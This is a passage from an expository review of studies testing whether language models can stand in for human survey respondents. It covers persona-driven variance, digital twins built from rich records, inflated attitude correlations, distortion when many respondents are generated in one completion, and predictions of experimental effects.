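How familiar a question is may matter more than the size of the model. Morris, Leff and Enns report a later Verasight test of digital twins in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Polls on presidential approval appear constantly, so a model can come close by having learned the usual result. Accuracy on such a question is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on questions nobody has asked before, where a simulated survey would save the most work.

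## Simulated respondents matched one to one with real people

Wang's near-zero correlations within countries came from two small models and personas with 20 attributes. Other researchers have tried the same task with stronger models or far more information about each person, comparing each simulated answer with the real person's answer. Their correlations range from about 0.2 to 0.6, and much of that variation seems to come from their choice of questions.

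### How strongly a persona determines the answer

Suchecki and Florès drew 14,000 respondents from the European survey that Wang used, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 of the person's recorded attributes: their country, nine facts (such as age, education and health), and their ratings of how important 21 values were to them (such as following rules or caring for nature). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, one per prompt.

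Their measure of how strongly the persona determines an answer takes two steps. They first fit a regression that predicts the answers to a question from the 31 attributes, and test it on people left out of the fitting. This gives R², the share of the variance in the answers that the attributes predict. They do this separately for the human answers and for each model's answers. But a high R² may only mean that a model's answers hardly vary, so the second step converts the result into units of human variance:

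persona-driven variance = R² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(human answers)

The question on interest in politics shows why the second step matters. The attributes predict 41 per cent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, about twice the human share, but those answers have only 13 per cent of the human variance. The persona-driven variance is therefore about 0.05, compared with 0.21 among people. On most questions, the model's persona-driven variance is larger than the human one. The table gives averages over all 15 questions. Its rows do not multiply exactly, because an average of products differs from a product of averages.

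| | Real people | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Variance ratio | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Persona-driven variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

Gemini's variance ratio of 0.87 is fairly close to 1, but most of its variation is between personas, whereas most human variation is among people with the same attributes. Gemini thus resembles the hypothetical simulator discussed earlier, which relied too heavily on the persona. On six questions, Gemini's answers varied more than human answers did. On the question of whether children should learn obedience, the persona-driven variance alone was 1.22 for both models, more than the entire human variance.

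The models relied on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. Belief in equal treatment accounted for 67 per cent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, but only 14 per cent in people's answers, where country was the best predictor. Someone who values equality may still oppose redistribution, but GPT-5-mini produced this combination much too rarely.

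Suchecki and Florès used the human answers to estimate the conditional mean, which is the average answer for people with a given profile. Gemini's answers correlated with this mean at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, while the people's own answers correlated with it at only 0.44. Suchecki and Florès conclude that the models give the answer typical of a profile instead of behaving like one person who fits it. They are right that the models' answers lack variation within profiles, but a simulator that returned the exact conditional mean would have a correlation of 1, and both models fall far short of that. The square of 0.59 is about 0.34, so the human conditional mean accounts for roughly a third of the variance in Gemini's answers, while the profile attributes account for 70 per cent. By this rough calculation, the human pattern accounts for only about half of the differences between Gemini's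 personas and about 40 per cent of those between GPT-5-mini's.

The same figures explain the correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with the matched people. A model that has only the persona can predict a person's answers only as far as the persona does, so its correlation with that person should be about its correlation with the conditional mean multiplied by √R². For Gemini this is 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26, close to the 0.28 observed. Most of the gap from a perfect correlation therefore comes from the persona, which limits the correlation to about 0.44, as calculated earlier. The fall from 0.44 to 0.28 comes from the models' misuse of the attributes. Both models still have higher correlations than the 0.19 expected from a perfect random draw, because their answers vary less within profiles.

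Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so these results run against his commercial interest.

### Asking again, and removing attributes

Asking each persona the same question several times produced little of the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès put every question to 1,000 personas three times. They used only GPT-5-mini, because they had run Gemini at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical (which must also have reduced the variation in Gemini's main results). Two runs gave exactly the same answer in 70.5 per cent of cases. The variance between runs was 0.098 in human units, or 12 per cent of the 0.808 that the attributes leave unexplained among people.

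More of this variation would still only be noise of the kind described earlier. Unlike differences between real people, it does not last from one run to the next or carry over to related questions.

In another experiment, Suchecki and Florès removed the three attributes that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. In one version they deleted the lines from the persona, and in another they kept the lines but replaced the values with "not recorded".

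| | Full persona | Three attributes deleted | Three marked "not recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Persona-driven variance | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Share of the most common answer | 45% | 55% | 55% |

The persona-driven variance should fall when the persona contains less information. The fall in total variance is the more serious failure, because removing a line from the description does not change the people described. A faithful simulator would keep the total variance the same, with less of it between profiles and more within them, but GPT-5-mini's answers became more uniform. For life satisfaction, removing health, main activity and feelings about household income cut the variance to about a fifth. A researcher who uses short personas because little is known about a population may therefore get simulated respondents who seem to agree with one another,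 with nothing in their answers to indicate the missing information.

The model also relied more on the 28 remaining attributes. Their persona-driven variance was 0.18 when the persona was complete and 0.23 after the deletion, an increase that offset about a fifth of the loss. On two questions about immigration, the persona-driven variance rose instead of falling, and openness to new experiences became the best predictor. Adding or removing a line of the persona can therefore change how the model uses all the others.

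### Digital twins built from 500 answers

If 31 attributes predict people's attitudes weakly, the obvious remedy is to supply more. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested this with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered some 500 questions. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on decision-making, and took an average of 145 minutes to answer. (The project also appeared under the title *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*.)

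The researchers put a person's complete answers into the prompt and had GPT-4.1 respond as that person. They then ran 19 preregistered studies, with plans published before data collection, on both the people and their twins. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. Many of these outcomes were new, so the model could not have seen their results in training.

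Peng and colleagues measure the distance between each twin's answer and the matching person's answer as a fraction of the scale's length, and define accuracy as one minus the average distance. The twins scored 0.748.

| Source of the answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 |
| GPT-4.1 with no information about the person | 0.734 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 |
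| GPT-4.1 with all the person's answers | 0.748 |
| The same people answering twice (different tasks) | 0.817 |

Random guesses score well because this measure gives credit for near misses. On average, a random guess is a quarter of the scale away from a person who answers in the middle and half the scale away from a person who answers at the end. The model scored ten points higher by giving plausible answers without knowing anything about the person. Giving it about 500 recorded answers added another 1.4 points, almost all of it from the 14 demographic attributes.

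The correlation between twins and people, calculated across people for each outcome, averaged 0.197. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. Unlike accuracy, it improved when the twins had the full set of answers. An invented example shows how correlation and accuracy can differ. Three people answer 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 5, 5, 5 | 0.89 | none |
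| Simulator B | 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 1 |

Simulator A's answers are close to everyone's but don't show how people differ from one another. Simulator B ranks people correctly, but its answers are at the wrong level. Accuracy depends on getting the level right, especially when most people answer alike, while correlation is unaffected by the level. In the mega-study's clearest example, a question about feeling a lack of control, the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

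The recorded answers did carry information about individuals, and accuracy alone would not have shown this. But that information did not correct the average or spread of the twins' answers. Their averages were off by 0.35 human standard deviations, making them about as accurate as a random survey of eight people. Their standard deviation was smaller than the human one for 154 of the 164 outcomes (94 per cent).

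A mean correlation of 0.197 is hard to judge without knowing how well the 500 answers could predict the new ones. As one indication, Peng and colleagues estimate that XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, would need about 180 participants' answers to the new question to match the twins' correlation. A twin needs none, so it has some value when nobody has asked the question yet. This difference also makes comparisons with regression somewhat unequal. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), the 64-country study that Wang cites, the regressions that beat the language models were trained on the survey's own answers about well-being, which the models did not receive.

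### Interviews and a German panel

Two studies report much better predictions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and took a personality test, then answered the same questions again two weeks later. The first version of the study was one of the earliest on digital twins, and a later revision repeated the simulations with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5.

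Here accuracy is the share of survey questions on which the simulation picked exactly the person's answer.

| Source of the answers | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics alone, the model did only slightly better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that rule and the people's own consistency. The researchers also compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations built from demographics agreed with the generic one 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. Using the interview and survey answers lowered agreement with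 the generic simulation to 64 per cent and raised agreement with the real person to 73 per cent. It also brought the spread of simulated answers closer to the human spread, raising the ratio of simulated to human standard deviations from 0.70 to 0.87, which is a variance ratio of about 0.76.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. The researchers set aside 183 questions at random and built simulated twins of 500 participants from up to 766 of each person's other answers. Three downloadable models, with 14 to 30 billion parameters, answered the 183 questions under various combinations of prompt style, amount of information and step-by-step reasoning. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and the best correlation was 0.59.

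These two figures come from different models. Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, with a correlation of 0.50, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, with an accuracy of 76.7 per cent. Both figures are the best of 60 combinations that the researchers compared on the same questions, so a new test would probably give slightly lower ones. Still, every model reached a correlation of at least 0.44 when given all the information, whatever the prompt style. The ratio of simulated to human standard deviations averaged between 0.88 and 1.07 depending on the model, so there was no general loss of spread.

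### Why the results differ so much

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable because the studies score answers differently. Peng and colleagues give partial credit on every question, Park and colleagues count only exact matches, and Kinzinger and Hartmann give partial credit on ordered and numerical scales but not on unordered categories. As a result, 75 per cent accuracy with partial credit can be a much weaker result than 73 per cent without it.

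Correlations also depend on how researchers calculate them. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team correlated answers across questions for each person. As we saw earlier, a simulator can score high on this measure without any information about individuals, and that seems to have happened with the personality results. When the simulator had only demographics, its personality scores correlated with the real ones at 0.73, yet its average error was 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as if it had given everyone the sample average. The correlation could still be high because people in general score higher on some traits than on others, and a model can reproduce that pattern for everyone.

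This cannot explain the favourable results, though. Giving everyone the most common answer would match 59.3 per cent of answers exactly in Park's survey data, so a simulation that reaches 72.8 per cent must be using information about individuals. Kinzinger and Hartmann calculated their correlation of 0.59 across people, separately for each question, just as Peng and colleagues did.

Better models explain only a little of the difference, although the German study used small ones. Park and colleagues also gave the interviews and survey answers to a small downloadable model, Qwen3.5-27B, which matched 69.0 per cent of the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8 per cent with the same information and 60.4 per cent with demographics instead. In this study, the information about the person made about three times as much difference as the choice between these two models.

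The relevance of the information to the question seems to matter more than its quantity. Peng and colleagues supplied some 500 answers per person, so quantity alone does not explain the results. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. They had excluded survey questions that overlapped substantively with the interview, but by their own count the interviews still contained an explicit answer to about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In their economic games, where participants divided or invested real money, the extra information did not help. The average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.28 from predicting the sample average for everyone.

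The German questions were closely related to the information in the prompt, because the researchers split a single pool of questions at random. About two-thirds of the 183 questions concerned migration, housing and household equipment, employment, or income and taxes. Only seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. Working hours and occupation predict a person's income much better than they predict whether that person would share a particular news article.

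Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German panel contains more information about individuals per question than Twin-2K-500 does. Their baselines are at least as good evidence that the German questions were easier to predict. Given only 38 demographic items, their twins reached correlations of 0.25 to 0.36, higher than the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues obtained from full records. By the √R² limit, an average correlation of 0.59 also requires the recorded answers to explain at least about 35 per cent of the variance in the predicted questions, compared with 19 per cent for the European attitude questions. The German result is good evidence that twins can fill gaps in a survey from closely related answers, but much weaker evidence that they can predict reactions to something new.

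A direct test would have one model predict the same people's answers to both kinds of question from the same records. Until someone runs that test, the relevance of the data is the most plausible explanation, but it is not established.

### Economic preferences in 74 countries

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, extended one-to-one matching well beyond the United States and Europe. They simulated about 70,000 respondents to the Global Preference Survey, which measures patience, altruism, trust, and willingness to take risks, return favours and punish unfairness. Each persona stated the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skills. Seven models answered in the local language, and one of them, GPT-4o mini, also answered in English.

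The agreement with individuals was systematic but modest. Across models and preferences, the correlation within a country was positive in about 85 per cent of cases. It was positive in nearly all cases for risk-taking and patience, but in only 51 per cent for trust, about what chance would produce. The models reproduced many of the differences by age, gender and cognitive ability, and the prompt included all three characteristics.

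Agreement was worse at the level of countries, the reverse of what Wang found with the European survey. The models captured differences between cultures only partly, and their national averages corresponded poorly to the real ones. Agreement on national averages varied with a country's economic development and digital infrastructure, but not with its population or number of internet users. Whether simulated surveys reproduce groups or individuals better therefore depends on the subject, the countries and the prompt, so a researcher has to check both.

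### What matching adds, and the noise in a single answer

Each simulated respondent has a real counterpart, so the two samples contain the same mix of people. An error in that mix therefore cannot cancel an error in the answers, as it can when a researcher compares a simulation with published percentages. Matching also lets the researcher use the human answers to estimate how much the persona could predict. Without that estimate, the researcher cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.28 is close to the limit or far below it.

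The method is weak because it treats one recorded answer as the truth about a person. People misread questions, change their minds and answer differently depending on their mood. When Park's participants answered survey questions with ordered options twice, two weeks apart, their answers correlated at 0.76. If the difference is random noise, even a simulator that returned everyone's stable opinion would correlate at only √0.76, or 0.87, with a single answer. That limit is far too high to explain correlations of 0.2 or 0.3.

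Many researchers allow for noise in people's answers by dividing a simulation's accuracy by the people's own consistency. For Park's best simulation this gives 72.8/79.5, or 92 per cent. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75 per cent on the same scale. A simulation's accuracy can also exceed people's consistency. Suppose people give their stable opinion on a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Two answers from the same person then agree 82 per cent of the time, while a simulator that always gave the stable opinion would match either answer 90 per cent of the time.

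Noise in people's answers also makes their stable opinions look less predictable than they are, which could have exaggerated the contrast that Suchecki and Florès found. They tested this by assuming different levels of human reliability, the share of the variance in answers that is not noise. With a reliability of 0.7, the attributes would explain 27 per cent of the variance in people's stable opinions, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-5-mini after a similar correction. Noise alone could account for the whole gap on a typical question only if human reliability were about 0.22, meaning that more than three-quarters of the variance in answers was noise. The retest figures from Park's participants make that very unlikely, although they come from another country and other questions.

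The correction does change what the repeat-answer test means. If the reliability is 0.7, noise makes up 0.30 of the human variance, and lasting differences between people with the same profile make up about 0.51. GPT-5-mini's variation between runs, at 0.098, is then about a third of the human noise, and it replaces none of the lasting differences. To estimate those differences, researchers must ask the same people at least twice, but in most surveys used to test simulations, people answer only once.

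## Correlations and regressions computed from simulated answers

In 1950, W. S. Robinson asked whether correlations calculated from data on areas also hold among individuals. A similar question is whether correlations calculated from the rows of a simulated survey also hold among real people. The first two large tests of this had different results.

### Algorithmic fidelity and its first tests

Argyle and colleagues, who introduced silicon sampling in 2023, proposed a standard called "algorithmic fidelity", which is how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model's output match those in human groups. Their most demanding test used the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of American voters. They wrote eleven of each person's real answers into a mock interview and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, supply the twelfth.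 They measured the association between each pair of items with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The mean difference between the human and simulated values was 0.026.

This test did not examine how two simulated answers relate to each other, because each simulated answer was paired with a real answer from the prompt. Cramér's V also has no sign, so it cannot reveal a reversed relationship. GPT-3 did get the direction of the main partisan relationships right. In a separate test, Argyle and colleagues gave it each person's party, ideology and other attributes, and the simulated votes correlated with the reported ones at 0.90 to 0.94 in three presidential elections. The match was poor for independents who leaned towards neither party.

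Bisbee and colleagues used regressions instead. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES and had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer as each one, rating social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every simulated average was within one human standard deviation of the real one, and the order of the groups was largely right, but the simulated ratings varied less than the human ones. They then regressed the ratings on the persona's attributes. Each coefficient estimates the difference in rating associated with one attribute when the others are held fixed.

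Of these coefficients, 48 per cent differed significantly from the human ones, and 32 per cent of those, or about 15 per cent of the total, had the opposite sign. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate, the effect of party was too strong, and the coefficients for the other attributes were much less accurate. With thousands of respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the 48 per cent includes some errors of little practical importance, but the reversed signs are more serious. As explained earlier, correct conditional means would have made all these coefficients correct, because the persona stated every predictor.

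The two studies used different models, and their statistics also measure different things. Older people might lean Republican in both the human and the simulated data, which would make the simple association between age and vote look right. A regression that holds party fixed estimates how vote varies with age among people of the same party, and a language model that relies mostly on party labels can get that wrong.

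Bisbee and colleagues also showed how such errors would distort the planning of a study. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many partisans to survey to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. The simulated rise was larger than the human one (12.5 points against 7.8), and the simulated standard deviation was about half the human one. The simulated figures therefore imply a sample of just 33 people, while the human figures imply nearly ten times as many. After OpenAI updated the model, the same prompt also gave less extreme ratings in July 2023 than it had in April.

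### Attitudes that fit together too well

A person's view on gun control often predicts their view on taxes. Political scientists use the term "constraint" for the extent to which one attitude predicts another. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured constraint for 52 attitude questions in the 2024 General Social Survey and for 28 language models that answered as demographic personas.

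One measure of constraint is the share of the variance in the 52 answers captured by their first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most. That share would be about 2 per cent if no two answers were correlated, 12 per cent if every pair correlated at 0.1, and 31 per cent if every pair correlated at 0.3. The other measure uses the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and 0 when at least one answer can be calculated exactly from the others. The simulated respondents had substantially more constraint than real people did.

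Barrie and Cerina measured constraint again after controlling for the personas' demographic traits, to find out where the extra constraint came from. Constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so demographic traits account for much more of the agreement between attitudes in the simulated data than in the human data.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the persona explains 10 per cent of the variance in each of two opinions among real people, but 60 per cent in a simulation. In both populations, the average opinions for different personas correlate at 0.8, and the opinions of people with the same persona correlate at 0.1. W. S. Robinson's equation, with personas in place of areas, gives these correlations for the whole population:

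- Real people: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17
- Simulation: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

Comparing only people with the same persona brings both figures down to 0.1. The simulated correlation falls much further because the persona produced most of it. This is the error described earlier, in which the persona drives variation too strongly, and it is consistent with the exaggerated correlations Bang and colleagues found.

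Barrie and Cerina also found that the models overemphasise the leading dimension of opinion and lack some of the secondary ones. If the leading dimension ran from liberal to conservative, for example, a secondary one might separate people who agree about taxes but disagree about religion. A simulated public without that secondary dimension would contain too few people with mixed views, and a researcher would overestimate how ideological the real public is. The personas may contribute to this. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) observes that most personas consist of a short description or a few demographic attributes and omit psychological traits, values and behaviour, which could distinguish people who are demographically alike.

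### Believing a false claim and sharing it

People sometimes share claims they do not believe, either because the claims are funny or to show which side they are on. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, tested whether simulated respondents distinguish believing a claim from sharing it. They used three online surveys of 377 to 708 participants each, who rated false claims such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals." The profiles given to the models listed each participant's demographics, attitudes, media habits and personal network (the people they discuss things with). The table shows the rank correlation between believing the claims and being willing to share them.

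| | Health (United States) | Climate (United States) | Pandemic politics (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
| Simulated respondents | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |

The models answered the belief and sharing questions in separate prompts, so only the profile connected the two answers about a claim. The profile also predicted both answers too well, explaining 58 to 87 per cent of the variance in the simulated answers but 4 to 23 per cent in people's answers. A health agency that took the simulated data at face value would have reason to think that correcting false beliefs would stop most of the sharing.

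The size of the gap needs some caution because Choi and colleagues averaged their models' answers before calculating these figures, and averaging raises correlations by reducing random variation. Suppose the profile determines half of the variance in one model's answers about belief and sharing, moving both in the same direction, and the rest is random noise. Belief and sharing then correlate at 0.5. If ten such models respond to the profile in the same way, their averaged answers correlate at 0.91.

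Noise in people's answers widens the gap further by lowering the human correlations. If 30 per cent of the variance in each human measure were noise, the underlying human correlations would be about 0.87, 0.60 and 0.49. The health correlation would then be close to its simulated counterpart, but the other two would remain well below theirs. Still, Suchecki and Florès found that the persona explained about 70 per cent of the variance in single models' answers, so averaging is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

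Another finding from the study depends much less on averaging. When Choi and colleagues removed the network information from the regressions, predictions for people became noticeably worse, but predictions for simulated respondents hardly changed. Removing attitudes and behaviour caused most of the loss in predictive accuracy in the simulated data. Random noise cannot produce this contrast, because it lowers the explained variance by about the same proportion with or without the network information. A researcher studying how misinformation spreads between friends would find almost no role for friends in the simulated data, even though the prompt described them.

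The models' written reasoning has the same emphasis. Across 42,583 reasoning texts, the models often mentioned trust in science and political leaning but seldom networks. In passages from one open training dataset, several of the same attitudes often appear alongside misinformation. This is consistent with the models having learned the best-known explanations from published research, but doesn't prove that they did.

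Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, conclude from results like these that the relationships in a simulated survey should match the human ones and be "no cleaner". A correlation can therefore fail by being too strong as well as too weak. They add that the human correlation can change with question order. In one experiment they cite, people's ratings of their life in general and of one area of it correlated at 0.32 when one question came first and at 0.67 when the other did. A fair test therefore needs human answers to the same questions in the same order.

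### Respondents who share one completion

Simulated correlations also depend on whether the researcher requests one respondent at a time or has the model write many in a single completion (the text generated in reply to one prompt). This choice has no equivalent in a human survey. Some applied studies have requested 30 to 50 respondents at once. A language model generates text from beginning to end, so the first respondent's answers in a completion become part of the input for the second's.

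Thomas S. Robinson (2026), a political scientist at the London School of Economics (not the W. S. Robinson of 1950), measured the effect of this choice in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*. He took 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. Two downloadable models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, generated 19 values for each profile, including trust in institutions, well-being and income. Each prompt also contained three other people's profiles with their real answers. The two versions differed only in whether the model generated one respondent or ten per completion.

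The nineteen variables form 171 pairs. For each pair, Robinson calculated the within-country correlation and compared it with the human one. In the table, strength is the average absolute correlation, and error is the average distance from the human correlation.

| | Strength | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.193 | – |
| Assuming that every correlation is zero | 0 | 0.193 |
| Qwen, one respondent at a time | 0.360 | 0.183 |
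| Qwen, ten at a time | 0.459 | 0.278 |
| Llama, one respondent at a time | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| Llama, ten at a time | 0.596 | 0.415 |

Even when the models generated respondents one at a time, the simulated correlations were almost twice as strong as the human ones. By this measure of error, they were barely better than assuming that no two variables are related. Generating ten respondents at a time made the correlations much less accurate. The increase in error persisted when Robinson lowered the randomness of the models' output and when he removed an instruction to preserve realistic variation between individuals.

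To find out whether the earlier answers were responsible, he wrote them himself. In one version, the prompt described ten people with identical profiles and supplied answers for the first nine, each giving a body mass index (from 20 to 36) and the number of minutes spent sitting per day (from 120 to 600). In the positive pairing, people with a higher index sat longer. The negative pairing used the same numbers but matched them in reverse, so that people with a higher index sat less.

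The model then generated the tenth person. Robinson repeated this 54 times for each profile, changing the order of the nine people, and calculated the correlation across only the generated people. He ran the same experiment with trust in parliament and trust in the courts.

| | After positive pairing | After negative pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, body mass and sitting | 0.963 | −0.670 |
| Qwen, trust in parliament and courts | 0.985 | −0.647 |
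| Llama, body mass and sitting | 0.837 | −0.329 |
| Llama, trust in parliament and courts | 0.725 | 0.041 |

In three of the four cases, the pairing of the earlier answers reversed the sign of the later correlation. The profiles were identical, so they cannot explain the reversal. Earlier answers can therefore cause a correlation among later respondents, but the experiment does not show how. The model might pick up the relationship between the two variables, or it might continue each column of numbers separately. Differences in the average answer between orderings account for only part of the effect.

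In a further experiment, Qwen generated the earlier respondents' answers itself. When Robinson prevented it from using those answers while it generated the tenth respondent, the error in the health correlations fell from 0.367 to 0.197. With only one earlier respondent, the error fell from 0.324 to 0.213. One person's answers cannot show a correlation, so earlier answers can distort later ones even when they contain no correlation for the model to detect.

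### Better correlations with worse distributions

One drawback of generating respondents one at a time is that the distributions of single variables can be slightly further from the human ones. In the European data, Qwen's average error for these distributions was 12.7 per cent of the scale when it generated one respondent at a time and 11.5 per cent when it generated ten. Hiding the earlier answers also made these distributions less accurate, although it improved the correlations.

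Robinson also tried to repair the ten-at-a-time data afterwards by adjusting its correlations towards those of the one-at-a-time data. This reduced the correlation error for both models in all three datasets, which covered social attitudes, health, and income and work, but it made the distributions of the single variables less accurate in every case. Simply weakening every correlation by the same factor achieved nearly all of the improvement. In the health data, the repaired correlations were still less accurate than assuming a correlation of zero for every pair of variables.

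Lower correlation error did not always mean better regressions either. For Qwen's income and work data, the repair increased the average error of the regression coefficients from 0.032 to 0.124, although it improved the regressions in most other settings. Coefficients within the same regression can also move in different directions. The table shows two coefficients from a regression that uses Qwen's answers to predict trust in the police.

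| | People | One at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with democracy | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.593 |
| Happiness | 0.154 | 0.230 | 0.169 |

Generating ten at a time made the coefficient for democracy worse and the one for happiness better. A researcher who plans to run a particular regression therefore has to check it against human data, because a good average score across all the correlations does not show that this regression is accurate.

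### Whether the order of relationships survives

The same experiments contain the best evidence in favour of simulated correlations. When Robinson ranked the 171 pairs from the most negative correlation to the most positive, the ranking in the ten-at-a-time data agreed closely with the human one, at 0.86 for both models. Shrinking all the correlations by the best single factor cut the average error to about 0.10 for both ways of generating respondents. That factor came from the human answers, so a researcher without human data could not apply the same correction. But the improvement shows that much of the error was in the size of the correlations and that the models had learned a good deal about their pattern.

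A simulated survey may therefore help a researcher choose which relationships to study in a human sample, even when its estimates of their size are badly wrong. But the overall agreement of 0.86 overstates how well this would work. Some of the 171 pairs are obviously related, such as trust in parliament and trust in the courts, while others have little to do with each other. A model can achieve much of the agreement by separating these two groups. Researchers usually want to compare relationships when it is unclear which is stronger, and agreement on those could be much lower. The reversed coefficients in the study by Bisbee and colleagues are another reason for caution, although they came from a much older model.

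### Relationships learned from groups

One possible reason for the exaggerated correlations is that the models apply relationships between countries to individuals, which is the ecological fallacy. Published text often compares countries, and a model that learned that trusting countries are also happy might make trusting individuals happy too. Robinson raises this possibility but explains why his data do not establish it. Correlated country averages need not produce any correlation within countries, as in the earlier example of a simulator that adds random noise. And if human correlations are similar between and within countries, a model that learned only about individuals would produce the same pattern as one that applied country-level relationships to them.

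Simulated answers can reproduce relationships between groups without being accurate for individuals. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with four OpenAI models. Each prompt, in Czech, described one of 3,880 survey respondents by ten characteristics, including region, education and interest in politics. The models returned a probability of voting and a probability for each party, and the researchers added these up to obtain vote shares. The results were close to the official ones and recovered the known blocs of parties. The models' training data extended beyond 2021, so they may owe some of this accuracy to having learned the result. The researchers therefore also asked the models for the result directly, as a baseline.

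The researchers do not assume that the predictions for individuals are accurate, and a simulation can reproduce the blocs even if they are not. Each voter chooses one party, so votes for any two parties are always negatively correlated among individual voters. Across districts, the correlation can be positive, because two parties from the same bloc can both do well in the same places. A simulation that reproduces the blocs has therefore matched a correlation across districts, which has the opposite sign from the correlation among voters.

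## Simulated experiments: average effects and individual effects

In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to conditions, for example reading one of two messages about vaccination, and then asks everyone the same question. The difference between the average answers in the two conditions estimates the average effect of reading one message instead of the other. Simulated respondents have an advantage here over their use in ordinary surveys, because a bias that is the same in both conditions cancels out. If a model overstates support by 10 points in both, the difference is still right.

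Cancelling the biases matters because they can be large. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen language models on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training. The best model was about as accurate as a random sample of 49 people, which is typically off by 7 points on a question that divides the public evenly. If each condition had its own error of that size, the errors would obscure an effect of 2 or 3 points.

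### Predicting the results of 70 experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, provides the best evidence that simulations can predict average effects. The working paper became an article in *Nature* in 2026, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. For each experiment, they had GPT-4 answer as a range of hypothetical Americans in each condition, then compared the average simulated answers across conditions.

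The working paper reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects across 476 effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The published version, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, also found a strong correlation. Some of the results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted before the training cutoff. The correlation remained high for those studies, so memorization is unlikely to explain the main result.

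If predicted and actual effects jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.85 means that the intervention with the larger predicted effect also has the larger actual effect in about 82 per cent of pairs. With a correlation of 0.4, it does so in about 63 per cent.

However, the predicted effects were much too large. Bickley, an economist who wrote about the *Nature* article, puts them at about twice the real ones. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so the model can rank interventions well and still mislead anyone deciding whether an intervention is worth its cost. Exaggerated effects also lead researchers to recruit too few participants, as in the planning example from Bisbee and colleagues. If the predicted effect is twice the true one, a researcher who plans for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the predicted effect has a 29 per cent chance of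 detecting the true one.

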